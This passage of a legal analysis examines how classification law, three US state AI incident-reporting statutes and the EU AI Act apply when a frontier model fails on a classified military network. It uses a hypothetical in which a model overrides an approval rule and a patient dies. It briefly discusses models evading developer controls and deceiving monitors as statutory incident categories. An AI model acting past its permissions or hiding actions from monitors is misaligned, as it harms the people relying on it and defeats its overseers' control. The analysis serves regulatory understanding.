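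Some agreements also require prepublication review, in which the signer submits a manuscript to the government before anyone else may read it. People with access to closely held intelligence sign such an agreement. The duty applies even if the manuscript contains nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's book profits because he had skipped the review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that he had revealed no classified information. The procedure for challenging classifications does not cover documents that must go through this review, so an engineer who wanted to publish a paper about the flaw might have to dispute the reviewers' cuts through a separate process.

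Criminal law applies only to some of these breaches. Section 793 of the federal criminal code, part of the Espionage Act, makes it a crime to wilfully give national defence information to someone not entitled to it, if the person sharing it has reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. Section 798 covers codes and communications intelligence, such as the intercepts in the ship case. Section 1924 punishes contractors, among others, who knowingly remove classified documents and intend to keep them somewhere unauthorised. The maximum sentence is ten years under sections 793 and 798 and five years under section 1924. None of the three has an exception for a safety report to a state regulator. Breaking the procurement clause is a breach of contract, so the company could lose the deal, but nobody would go to prison for that breach alone.

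### The plasma case, fact by fact

The table applies these rules to the plasma case. Its entries are judgements based on the assumptions that the contract includes the procurement clause and that the agency's guide covers military movements and supplies but does not mention the behaviour of AI models. A real guide could change several entries.

| Fact | Probable status | Who decides | How certain |
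|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the contract | Free in general terms, unless the agency forbids disclosure or the subject is classified | Contracting agency | High for a deal the department has announced, lower for others |
| Model version | Restricted by contract unless already public; classified if the guide covers the system's configuration | Contracting officer, or the classifying official if the guide applies | Medium |
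| Prompt | Classified if it includes flight or stock details | Classifying official, through the guide | High for the full text, lower for a generic instruction within it |
| Output | Classified, because it identifies the shipment and the new flight | Classifying official, through the guide | High |
| Mission | Classified | Classifying official for the military command | High |
| The death | Free to repeat once the military announces it; its link to the shortage and the model is probably classified | Military service for the announcement, classifying official for the link | Medium |
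| The general flaw in the model | Disputed; probably unclassified if the developer can show it independently, but the contract may restrict disclosure | Developer at first, then the agency if it objects | Low |
| The fix | Free to include in a commercial model; changes on the classified network are classified or restricted | Developer for the commercial model, agency for the network | Medium |

The flaw and the fix are the facts that matter most to other customers, but they are among those a developer is less sure to be able to share. The fix is easier to release, because the developer can retrain its commercial model and sell the new version without explaining what prompted the change. A hospital that uses the model would get the fix if it updated, but if it kept the old version, it would have no warning of the dangerous fault.

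### A flaw reproduced with invented data

The developer could try to demonstrate the flaw without using anything from the classified network, so that it can describe the flaw openly. Suppose its uncleared staff invent a grocery distributor and give the model access to the distributor's bookings. The model may correct routine orders, but it needs a manager's approval to move infant formula. The staff then book two loads into the same refrigerated lorry. In a fifth of the runs, the model moves the formula without asking. The test uses only fictional records and runs on the developer's own computers. Can the government classify the result?

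The developer has a good argument that the government cannot classify the test result. Under the industrial security rule, information that a contractor originates outside the performance of a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received. The government must also own at least part of the information, control it, or have produced it or had it produced. Here the developer trained the model, invented the grocer and paid for the test, and buying a product does not give the government ownership of facts about its defects. The executive order also forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, and a test of whether a commercial model follows instructions arguably qualifies as such research.

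The argument is even stronger if the developer can prove it already knew about the flaw. If its staff had found the same behaviour in a routine test six months earlier, they did not learn it from the Secret log. A dated test report would be good evidence, so testing models thoroughly before a classified deployment also protects the developer's freedom to discuss them afterwards.

The agency could reply that the grocery test repeats the log's information in another form. The engineer saw two loads sharing one refrigerated space, an approval rule, and a forbidden change, and her colleagues reproduced all three with infant formula in place of plasma. Derivative classification includes generating classified information in a new form, and an official might see the test that way. If the agency's guide already classifies weaknesses in agents on the logistics network, the official could add that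 the weakness is the same wherever someone demonstrates it. The industrial security rule requires contractors to follow the guide when information was "previously identified as classified", but it is unclear how that requirement fits with the ownership condition shortly after it.

The agency could also dispute that the developer worked outside the contract. If the agency had asked for the investigation, or if the engineer had charged her hours to the support contract, the test would look like work for the government, and the company would lose much of its ownership argument. Having a separate team run the test with the company's own money would be safer, although that team would still need to know what to test.

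The hardest step is therefore the engineer's short message to her uncleared colleagues. She might write, "Check whether the model respects approval rules when two bookings conflict." The message names no clinic, flight or military unit, but it conveys what she learned from a Secret log. If that fact is classified, she discloses it by sending the message, even if the test her colleagues then run uses no classified information.

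She could ask the agency to approve that one sentence, which would be far easier for an official to review than the whole log. Or the company could run a broad set of tests on approval rules, covering hundreds of situations chosen without using the log. The incident would still be the reason for the tests, but a request to test approval rules in general reveals much less about what happened on the network. If the tests uncovered the flaw, the developer could point to a method that would have found it anyway.

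An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified, but a contractor that believes its own information "may or should be classified" must protect it as though it were and submit it to the interested agency, marked as awaiting a decision. If the engineer's company is unsure about the grocery test, it has to withhold the result until the agency decides. A company that sincerely believes the result is unclassified has no duty to submit it, though it takes the risk of being wrong, so the rules could favour a careless developer over a careful one.

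Even if the test result is unclassified and belongs to the developer, the developer probably can't freely disclose the result's connection with the Pentagon. "Our model sometimes overrides approval rules" describes a commercial product, but an enemy could learn where to look for a weakness from "We discovered this on a Secret logistics network", and an official could describe the resulting damage quite easily. The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new that itself meets the conditions for classification. Someone could combine the published flaw, the model's version number and the department's announcement that it uses the model, and conclude that the military's agents have the same fault. A developer that publishes the flaw would do well to leave out the version number and the date of discovery, at least until the military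 has installed the fix.

On balance, the developer has the better argument about a general flaw that it reproduces independently, and the agency has the better argument about the link. The procurement clause remains a problem either way, because it is unclear whether an unclassified flaw in the model would "pertain" to the contract. The agency would say it does, since it is paying for that model. The developer would answer that the flaw exists in every copy and would exist even if the Pentagon had never bought one. The developer's reading seems more sensible, because otherwise a single military sale could restrict what a company tells all its other customers about its main product. But a company that wants to keep the contract may prefer to ask permission.

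Under the clause, the company can still discuss unclassified information internally. Once the agency confirms that the engineer's sentence is unclassified, her colleagues can usually investigate the flaw and retrain the model immediately, unless the sentence is controlled unclassified information with tighter limits. They can do this work while the company waits for approval to warn outsiders.

### Why a state official usually cannot receive the classified version

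A developer might avoid these arguments by giving the state regulator the full classified account in confidence, but the regulator's staff may not have the clearances to receive it. The executive order lets a federal agency pass classified information to state governments, which it counts among "U.S. entities," if each recipient has the government's approval, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and has a need to know. Some state police and emergency officials hold clearances so that they can receive such information, but a lawyer or engineer in a state office that receives AI incident reports is much less likely to have one.

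Even with a clearance, a state official could receive the information only if the federal executive branch determined that the official needed it for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". Enforcing a state AI law arguably qualifies, since the definition is not limited to federal functions. But an agency that believes the state has no legitimate interest in its use of the model can decide otherwise, and the order gives the state no right to sue over the decision.

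The official would also need an approved place to read and store the report, and the state would have to keep it out of the databases and public records procedures it uses for other reports. If the state wanted an outside expert to examine the log, it would have to find one with a clearance and persuade the federal government that this person needed to see it.

Even if the state had all of this in place, the developer could not send the report on its own initiative. The provision on state governments lets one federal agency pass on another's information without asking, unless the originating agency has required its consent, but it does not extend this permission to contractors. In the plasma case, the agency would have to release the report itself or authorise the developer to do so.

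The order has an emergency exception, but the agency again decides whether to use it. When there is an imminent threat to life, the agency's head or a designee may authorise disclosure to people who are not normally eligible. If the same model were about to delay plasma for other clinics, the agency could use this power to brief the developer's uncleared engineers that day. It could probably brief a state official too, if that would help prevent deaths. Once the danger had passed, the exception would not cover a report about what went wrong, and the information would still be classified.

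## State laws on critical safety incidents

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" involving their models to a state office. The three laws define that term in nearly the same words, and none mentions classified systems. A developer that learns of a failure on a classified network has to work out its reporting duty from general definitions, an exclusion for federal activity and, in California, a clause about federal contracts. It must also check whether federal secrecy law permits the report.

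California acted first, enacting SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's archived copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act took effect at the start of 2026. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 but soon replaced the text with one much closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the new version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July. He said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, as WTTW News reported in *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so in December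 2026 only California's duty is in force.

### Who reports, to whom and how fast

The duty to report applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. An integrator that builds someone else's model into its own software does not have to report, and neither does the agency that uses that software. In the plasma case, only the developer might have to report to a state, although it knows less than the integrator or the medical command.

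| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When it has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
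| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Recipient of the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Contents | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short plain statement, whether it involved the developer's internal use | Same | Same |
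| Public records requests | Report is exempt | Report is exempt | Report is exempt |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The states' reporting deadlines differ in both length and what starts them. California's period starts when the developer "discovers" an incident, and a company could argue that it hasn't discovered one until it has confirmed the facts. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief that an incident occurred is enough. A developer that cannot read a classified system's logs may never have more than a reasonable belief, so this difference could determine whether it has to report at all.

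The lower standard creates a problem if the only employee who holds the belief has a security clearance. Courts often treat what an employee learns on the job as known to her employer. If they did so here, the 72 hours could begin when the developer's engineer connects the model's change with the death, even though she is not allowed to tell the colleagues who file the company's reports. None of the three laws addresses this.

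The 24-hour rule fits classified systems better because it doesn't name a specific recipient. The developer must tell "an authority" appropriate to the nature of the incident, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. If a faulty agent was still rearranging medical cargo, the developer could plausibly comply by warning the military command, which is allowed to see the classified details and can switch the agent off. It is less clear whether the developer would still have to report to the state. California and New York make the ordinary report "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could mean that an urgent warning replaces it. The Illinois law lacks those words, so both duties probably apply there.

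All three laws exempt the reports from public records requests, but the state offices may pass them on. Officials in California and Illinois may send them to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to national security. New York's office may send them to other government bodies, and may consider national security but does not have to. A developer therefore cannot promise the Pentagon that a report will stay with the office that received it.

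New York's law also applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. A commercial model sold nationwide easily meets that test, but a government version that the company trained in California and runs only on federal servers in Virginia might fall outside the law if a court treated it as a separate model.

The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million the previous year, and only a state's attorney general can sue to collect them. A first violation could therefore cost a company at most 0.2% of its annual revenue, while an employee who discloses classified information to spare the company that penalty risks prison.

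### Four kinds of incident

A failure counts as a critical safety incident if it fits one of four descriptions:

- Weight theft: someone copies, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) without authorisation, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- Catastrophic harm: harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised.
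- Loss of control: the loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

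This definition alone excludes many of the errors that a military model is likely to make. If nobody had caught the false report about the Chinese ship, and the boarding had led to a battle in which sixty sailors died, the state laws would probably not have required anyone to report the incident. The chatbot would have misidentified a cargo, which is none of the three behaviours, and people would have planned and approved the boarding.

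The same is true of a strike on a building that a model ranked highly because of an old database entry. A state could argue that an officer who approves a target every minute or two provides no meaningful oversight, but the model's conduct must also be something that would be murder or assault if a human did it. An analyst who lists the wrong building by honest mistake has committed neither.

### What the federal-activity exclusion covers

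Under the three laws, "catastrophic risk" also excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The effect of this exclusion differs for each of the four descriptions.

The exclusion applies most directly to catastrophic harm. Suppose a military AI agent, acting on lawful orders and without close supervision, disables a foreign power grid, and more than fifty hospital patients die. The deaths and the cyberattack would otherwise meet the definition, but the exclusion would remove the risk from it, so no state would be entitled to a report.

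Whether deception counts as an incident also depends on catastrophic risk, but the exclusion for federal activity may matter less in these cases. If a model on a military network learns to hide its actions from a monitor, a copy at a bank may do the same. The danger at the bank does not come from federal activity, so the developer could not rely on the exclusion to ignore it.

A bigger obstacle is that the definition requires the model to deceive the developer and subvert the developer's own controls. Anthropic cannot see the risk scores from the monitor on a classified copy of Claude. If the government or a contractor runs that monitor, a model that fooled it would arguably be deceiving the customer rather than Anthropic. OpenAI says it runs the classifiers on its own classified deployment, so the same behaviour by one of its models would fit the definition much more easily. If these accounts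 are accurate, the developer that keeps more control over its model would also have to report more of the model's deceptive behaviour.

The descriptions of weight theft and loss of control do not use the term "catastrophic risk", so they have no 50-person threshold, and a single injury is enough. The exclusion is part of that term's definition, so on the wording it does not apply to them either. If a foreign spy copied a model's weights from a Secret server and used the copy in an attack on a hospital that killed a patient, the developer would have to report the theft once it knew the facts, even though the server belonged to the military.

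A developer could reply that the legislatures meant to exclude federal operations entirely. Read literally, the laws require no report when a lawful operation kills sixty people but do require one when a loss of control injures one soldier, which is a strange result for laws mainly about catastrophe. A court might also hesitate to assume that a state wanted reports from inside military operations when the text does not clearly require them.

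The literal reading still seems better. The drafters used "catastrophic risk" in two of the descriptions and left it out of the other two, so a court would have to add words to extend the exclusion to those two. California's act requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings describe incident reports as a way to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The odd result also makes sense, because a lawful operation that kills sixty people may be what the government intended, and a state would learn little about the model from it. But nobody intends to lose control of a model, and the same fault could injure people in a civilian hospital.

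### Is a disobedient model engaged in "lawful activity"?

It is also unclear whether the exclusion applies when a model acts against orders. In the plasma case, the military was moving medical supplies, which is a lawful activity of the federal government, but the model overrode an approval rule without any official's authorisation. Whether the exclusion applies depends on which of these counts as the "activity".

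The agency would choose the broader description, arguing that government work includes mistakes and that a delivery of supplies remains lawful even if the driver takes a wrong turn. The state would answer that an activity "of the federal government" is one the government has decided to carry out, and that the government had decided against this one.

The definition of catastrophic risk gives the state some support. One of the three behaviours it lists is evading the control of the model's "user", and a user may be a federal agency. If everything a model did during a federal operation counted as federal activity, a model that escaped a federal user's control could never pose a catastrophic risk under these laws, even if it killed hundreds of people. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this. The more natural reading is that the exclusion covers the government's lawful use of a model,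 but not what the model does after evading the government's control.

The word "lawful" has less effect than one might expect. A change made without a supply officer's approval may break a department procedure without breaking any law. The word would matter more if the conduct followed an illegal order, such as an order to carry out an attack that violated the law of war. But a state emergency office is badly placed to decide whether a military order was legal, and it may not be allowed to read the order. The developer would probably ask the agency, which would have a strong reason to say it had acted lawfully.

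### California's contract-conflict clause

Under Section 5(d), California's act also does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body.

The Pentagon's standard disclosure clause bars contractors from releasing unclassified contract information to outsiders without written approval. If the contracting officer approves an incident report, the developer can obey both the contract and state law. The word "strictly" suggests that a conflict requires a real contradiction, which arises only if the officer refuses or doesn't answer before the deadline. On this reading, a developer that never asked for permission could not claim a conflict.

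The clause requires ten business days' notice, which normally amounts to two weeks. If the developer asks on the day it discovers the incident, it has one day left before California's 15-day deadline. But a public holiday would use up that day, and the officer has no deadline to answer.

A looser reading would help developers more, but it would make "strictly" almost meaningless and reward a developer for not seeking a federal officer's consent to report. Under this reading, a company might argue that the contract conflicts with the act as soon as it makes reporting depend on that consent, because the state's duty is unconditional.

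The words "to the extent" also limit the clause. If the contract forbids the developer to name the mission but allows it to describe a software fault, the developer may omit only the mission and must still report the rest.

The clause may not help a developer whose only contract is with an integrator. A subcontract with Palantir, for example, is not a contract "between a federal government entity and a frontier developer", even if it repeats the Pentagon's disclosure clause word for word. The subcontract could forbid the developer to disclose an incident that it must still report to California. The Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements, which are not ordinary procurement contracts, are a smaller problem because a court would probably consider them contracts in the everyday sense.

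The clause also lets the parties to a federal contract decide how much of California's law applies to them. An agency could insist on a term that forbids any report to a state, and a developer that would rather not report could accept it. The act makes no exception for terms written to avoid it. California could not easily check whether such a term exists, because the developers' full agreements are not public.

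Neither New York nor Illinois has an equivalent clause, so a developer that supplies the Pentagon could have an excuse in California that it lacks in the other two states. Those states also give it far less time to ask for permission.

### When federal law prevails

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Courts can also infer preemption when Congress has taken over a whole field of regulation, when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law would obstruct the federal law's purpose.

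A state reporting duty clearly gives way if a developer cannot complete the report without including classified information, because filing it would risk prosecution under the federal secrecy statutes. Section 5(e) of California's act provides that the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The New York and Illinois laws have no such provision, but they don't need one, because the Constitution applies whether or not a state law mentions it. All three laws also provide that they do not relieve anyone of duties under other laws, so a developer could not read them as permission to reveal classified information.

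Federal law preempts only the part of a state reporting duty that conflicts with it. If a developer can write the required statement without disclosing classified facts, it can obey both laws, so the fact that the incident happened on a classified network does not by itself excuse it from reporting.

Restrictions on unclassified information are a harder case, especially in New York and Illinois, where the developer has no contract-conflict clause to rely on. It would have to argue that the Pentagon's disclosure clause has the force of federal law because it comes from federal procurement rules, and that the state's reporting requirement interferes with those rules. Two Supreme Court decisions show how a court might approach this. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Court held that Arkansas could not require its own licence from a contractor building at an Air Force base, because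 the federal government had already judged the contractor fit for the job. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), it let North Dakota require suppliers to report the liquor they shipped to military bases.

An incident report looks more like the liquor reports, because the state requires information from the supplier and does not interfere with the military's choice of contractor. But the military did not need to keep its liquor orders secret from the state. The developer would have a much stronger case if a contracting officer had refused in writing to let it report, citing operational security, than if it relied on the clause alone.

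### Attempts to override the state laws altogether

The Trump administration and some members of Congress want to restrict state AI laws much more broadly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), their main attempts as of 29 November 2026 had been an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute.

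Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order governing classified information also came from a president, but it has much stronger legal backing because Congress has separately made it a crime to disclose many of the secrets it protects. No comparable federal statute forbids a developer from reporting an AI failure to California.

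In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly preempts state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Justice Department and xAI, which also supplies the classified networks, had sued over the Colorado act. Colorado replaced the act in May before any court ruled, so the suits did not settle how far federal law limits state regulation of AI. The act was also a different kind of law from the three that require incident reports.

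Congress could go further. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting.

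On 19 November Trahan published a plan to soften that provision. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that this "floor preemption" would leave in force state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. Her office had not released the full text by the end of the month. At a panel on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia still argued against a three-year bar, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

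According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill's prospects are uncertain because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and their approach to AI policy is still unclear. If federal law set only a floor, a state might defend its 72-hour deadline as more protective than a slower federal one. States cannot demand classified facts today, and none of this would change that. However, a federal ban on state incident reporting would remove the duty to send a state the unclassified part of a report.

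### The plasma case and its variants

The three laws share their definitions, so they lead to mostly the same results in the hypothetical case. Nobody accessed or altered the model's weights, one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and the model did not try to deceive its developer. The only description that could apply is loss of control.

None of the laws defines loss of control. On a broad reading, the military lost control when the model did what its instructions forbade and nobody stopped it before the harm occurred. On a narrow reading, the military never lost control, because people could still have stopped the model if they had noticed the error. The supply officer could have reversed the change, the integrator could have withdrawn the model's permissions, and the agency could have switched the model off.

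The laws also require the loss of control to "cause" the death. That sounds stricter than the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires only that a model "materially contributed" to the harm. The developer could point out that the clinic kept too little plasma and that the supply officer misread the situation. But if the original shipment would have saved the patient, these other failures probably would not stop a court from finding that the model's change was a cause of his death.

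The broad reading is plausible but far from certain, because it could make every harmful breach of an instruction count as a loss of control. A developer that knew all the facts would take a risk by not reporting, particularly in New York and Illinois, where a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to trigger the duty to report.

On day one, however, the developer does not know about the death, so no reporting period has begun. If the engineer later learns that a patient died because the plasma was late, the developer may have 15 days to report to California and, from January 2027, 72 hours to report to Illinois. New York's deadline would also be 72 hours if the model falls within that law's geographical limit. If the agent is still running with the same fault, the 24-hour rule could apply as well.

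In the near miss, the developer has no duty under any of the three laws, because nobody was hurt. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only a critical safety incident that poses an imminent danger. Even if the engineer found that the agent was about to delay plasma for ten clinics, the state laws would not require her company to warn the military until somebody had been hurt.

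The forbidden use is not reportable either. An officer asked the model to decide which of the wounded would get places on a flight, and it did. Nobody lost control of the model, even if a soldier it ranked last later died. The officer broke the developer's usage policy, and perhaps the contract, but such a breach is not a critical safety incident as the state laws define it, whether or not the officer's conduct was lawful.

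### Would a one-sentence notice be enough?

If the plasma failure qualifies, the developer might be able to comply while disclosing very little. It could write: "On 4 March a frontier model changed a record without the approval its instructions required, and a person died as a result." It would add that it considers this a loss of control causing death and that the incident did not involve its own internal use of the model.

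That would probably satisfy the wording of all three laws, which require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" describing it. None of them requires the incident report to name the customer, the place, the mission or the model's version. The developer may amend the report later to add any details the military releases. The statutes require a description of the incident and not a full investigation, though an attorney general might still object that "a record" is too vague to help anyone. New York's new office could eventually demand more, because it can make rules and may consider requiring further information after an incident.

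Secrecy is a harder obstacle than the wording. To explain why the incident qualifies, the developer has to connect the model to the death, and that connection is probably classified. An outsider who saw the notice could also compare its date with the military's casualty announcements. A notice that left out the death and described only the broken approval rule would be much easier to clear for release, but it would no longer describe a critical safety incident. Because the duty to report covers only serious failures, the developer has to include the fact that the agency has most reason to protect.

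The developer would therefore need the agency to approve the sentence before sending it. In California, the developer has 15 days to get an answer, and a refusal would give it a good argument under the contract-conflict clause if its contract is directly with the government. In New York and Illinois, it has three days. If the agency decided that the sentence was classified, federal secrecy law would excuse the developer in all three states. If the agency did not reply, the developer would risk a state penalty by withholding the sentence, or a breach of contract by sending it, and something worse than a breach if the sentence turned out to be classified.

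California already has a portal where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially, linked from the Office of Emergency Services' page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page gives no instructions for incidents on classified systems, and the portal, though confidential, is not approved for classified information. A developer's employee who entered the clinic's location there would be making an unauthorised disclosure, even if few state officials could read it.

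California's office must report annually on the incidents it has reviewed, starting from 1 January 2027. New York's annual reports begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. California's report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. The New York and Illinois reports must also include recommended changes to the law, relevant developments and any other information the state office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. All three states must leave out anything that would compromise national security. If a developer did report a failure from a classified network, the public might see it only as an unexplained addition to a total, or not see it at all.

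## European and British rules on incidents in defence and national security use

Developers that supply the Pentagon usually sell models in Europe too, and EU law gives them a separate duty to report. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Act excludes military AI systems, but no provision deals explicitly with the models inside them.

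### Excluded systems and regulated models

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to public and private organisations, so it covers an integrator as well as a defence ministry. It also covers systems that are not sold or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there only for those purposes. Without this provision, a logistics system running in Virginia could fall under the Act because a clinic on an American base in Germany acted on its output. The article also provides that the Act shall not "in any event" affect member states' powers over national security.

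Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones, whose faults could spread widely through the products built on them. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, put the threshold at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Where appropriate, it must also inform national authorities.

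A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death meets the Act's definition, without the proof that the model escaped control that the state laws might require. If the Act covers the plasma case at all, the wounded service member's death easily meets that definition.

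### The Code of Practice's deadlines

The Act does not set a deadline in days for these reports. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document developers can sign to help show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter, according to Kodama and Chen. Meta declined to sign and must show compliance another way.

| Type of harm | First report due within |
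|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved, even if it has no proof of the cause. For a disruption of critical infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion is enough, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

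The Code requires far more detail than the "short and plain statement" that the American states accept. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the required details: the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective action and the root cause. In the plasma case, most of these facts are in the Secret log or the medical command's records.

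Signatories must also look for serious incidents in outside sources, including the press. A developer that read about the Chinese ship in September would have had reason to check whether the chatbot ran on its model. It would not have had to report the error, because the error did not lead to any of the four harms.

### Does the duty follow a model into a military system?

Suppose the model in the plasma case also schedules deliveries for a hospital in Lyon. The argument that the developer must report the military failure starts with the wording of Article 2. The defence exclusion refers only to "AI systems", while two later paragraphs, on scientific research and on testing before release, refer to both systems and models. The drafters therefore exempted models in those paragraphs but not for defence. On this reading, the integrator and the ministry do not have to report the failure, but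 the developer does because it put the model on the civilian market. Article 55 is also meant to catch faults that can spread from one product to another, and a fault that first caused harm in military use is just as dangerous to the hospital.

EU courts also interpret security exceptions narrowly. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou writes that the EU's Court of Justice limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). She argues that the Act's exclusion may conflict with that ruling because it also covers private companies. She does not discuss models, but a court that agreed with her would probably not extend the exclusion to them.

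A developer that did not want to report could argue that a serious incident, by definition, happens to an AI system. If the Act does not apply to the military system, its malfunction cannot be a serious incident, and the developer knows only of a flaw that has not yet caused harm in a system the Act covers. According to the Act's preamble, a civilian system used for military purposes also falls outside the Act's scope. It would be strange to exempt an army's use of a complete commercial product but require a report on the model inside it. The clause on national security powers is not limited to systems, and a duty to describe a ministry's failed operation to EU officials arguably interferes with those powers.

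The Act defines an AI system by how it works, whatever its purpose, so a military agent is still an AI system even if its builder and user have no duties under the Act. Under this wording, the developer's duty to report still seems to apply.

The national security clause is a bigger obstacle, but it protects only the powers of EU member states. In *Schrems II* (2020), the Court of Justice held that the treaty provision behind the clause concerns member states alone. A developer could therefore invoke the clause if its system failed while in use by the French army, but not by the American army.

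Official guidance does not settle the matter. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents that September, but it concerns Article 73, a separate duty for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, and does not address Article 55. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered.

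Even if the military failure is not reportable, the developer may have to act on the flaw, because Article 55 also requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which under the Code include loss of control. If the developer reproduced the flaw in its commercial model with invented data, as in the grocery test, it could describe the result to the AI Office without mentioning the military incident.

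### Systems with both civilian and military uses

If an integrator sells the same logistics software to hospitals and armies, it must make the software comply with the Act, but under the preamble this should not affect an army's ability to use the software for defence. Article 2(3) excludes military systems only "in so far" as their purpose is military, which suggests that the Act treats each use separately. A death in a civilian hospital would therefore count as a serious incident for the integrator, but a death in a military field clinic would not.

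An exclusively military system can also come under the Act later. If the army used its logistics agent to deliver blood after a flood, this would count as a humanitarian use under the preamble, and the army would be responsible for compliance.

National security, which the Act excludes, is harder to separate from public security, which it covers. Vogiatzoglou explains that the Court of Justice distinguishes them partly by how serious and specific the threat is. A company can hardly apply that test while designing a product, and she expects suppliers that serve both markets to need at least two versions of a product.

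For now, the integrator probably has no reporting duty even for the civilian uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. These include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Once they apply, serious incidents will usually be reported to the AI Office by a company that builds a high-risk system on its own model, and to a national authority by an integrator that uses another company's model.

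The Omnibus did not change Article 2(3), Article 55 or the definition of a serious incident, so it is still unclear whether the defence exclusion covers models.

### Confidentiality and enforcement

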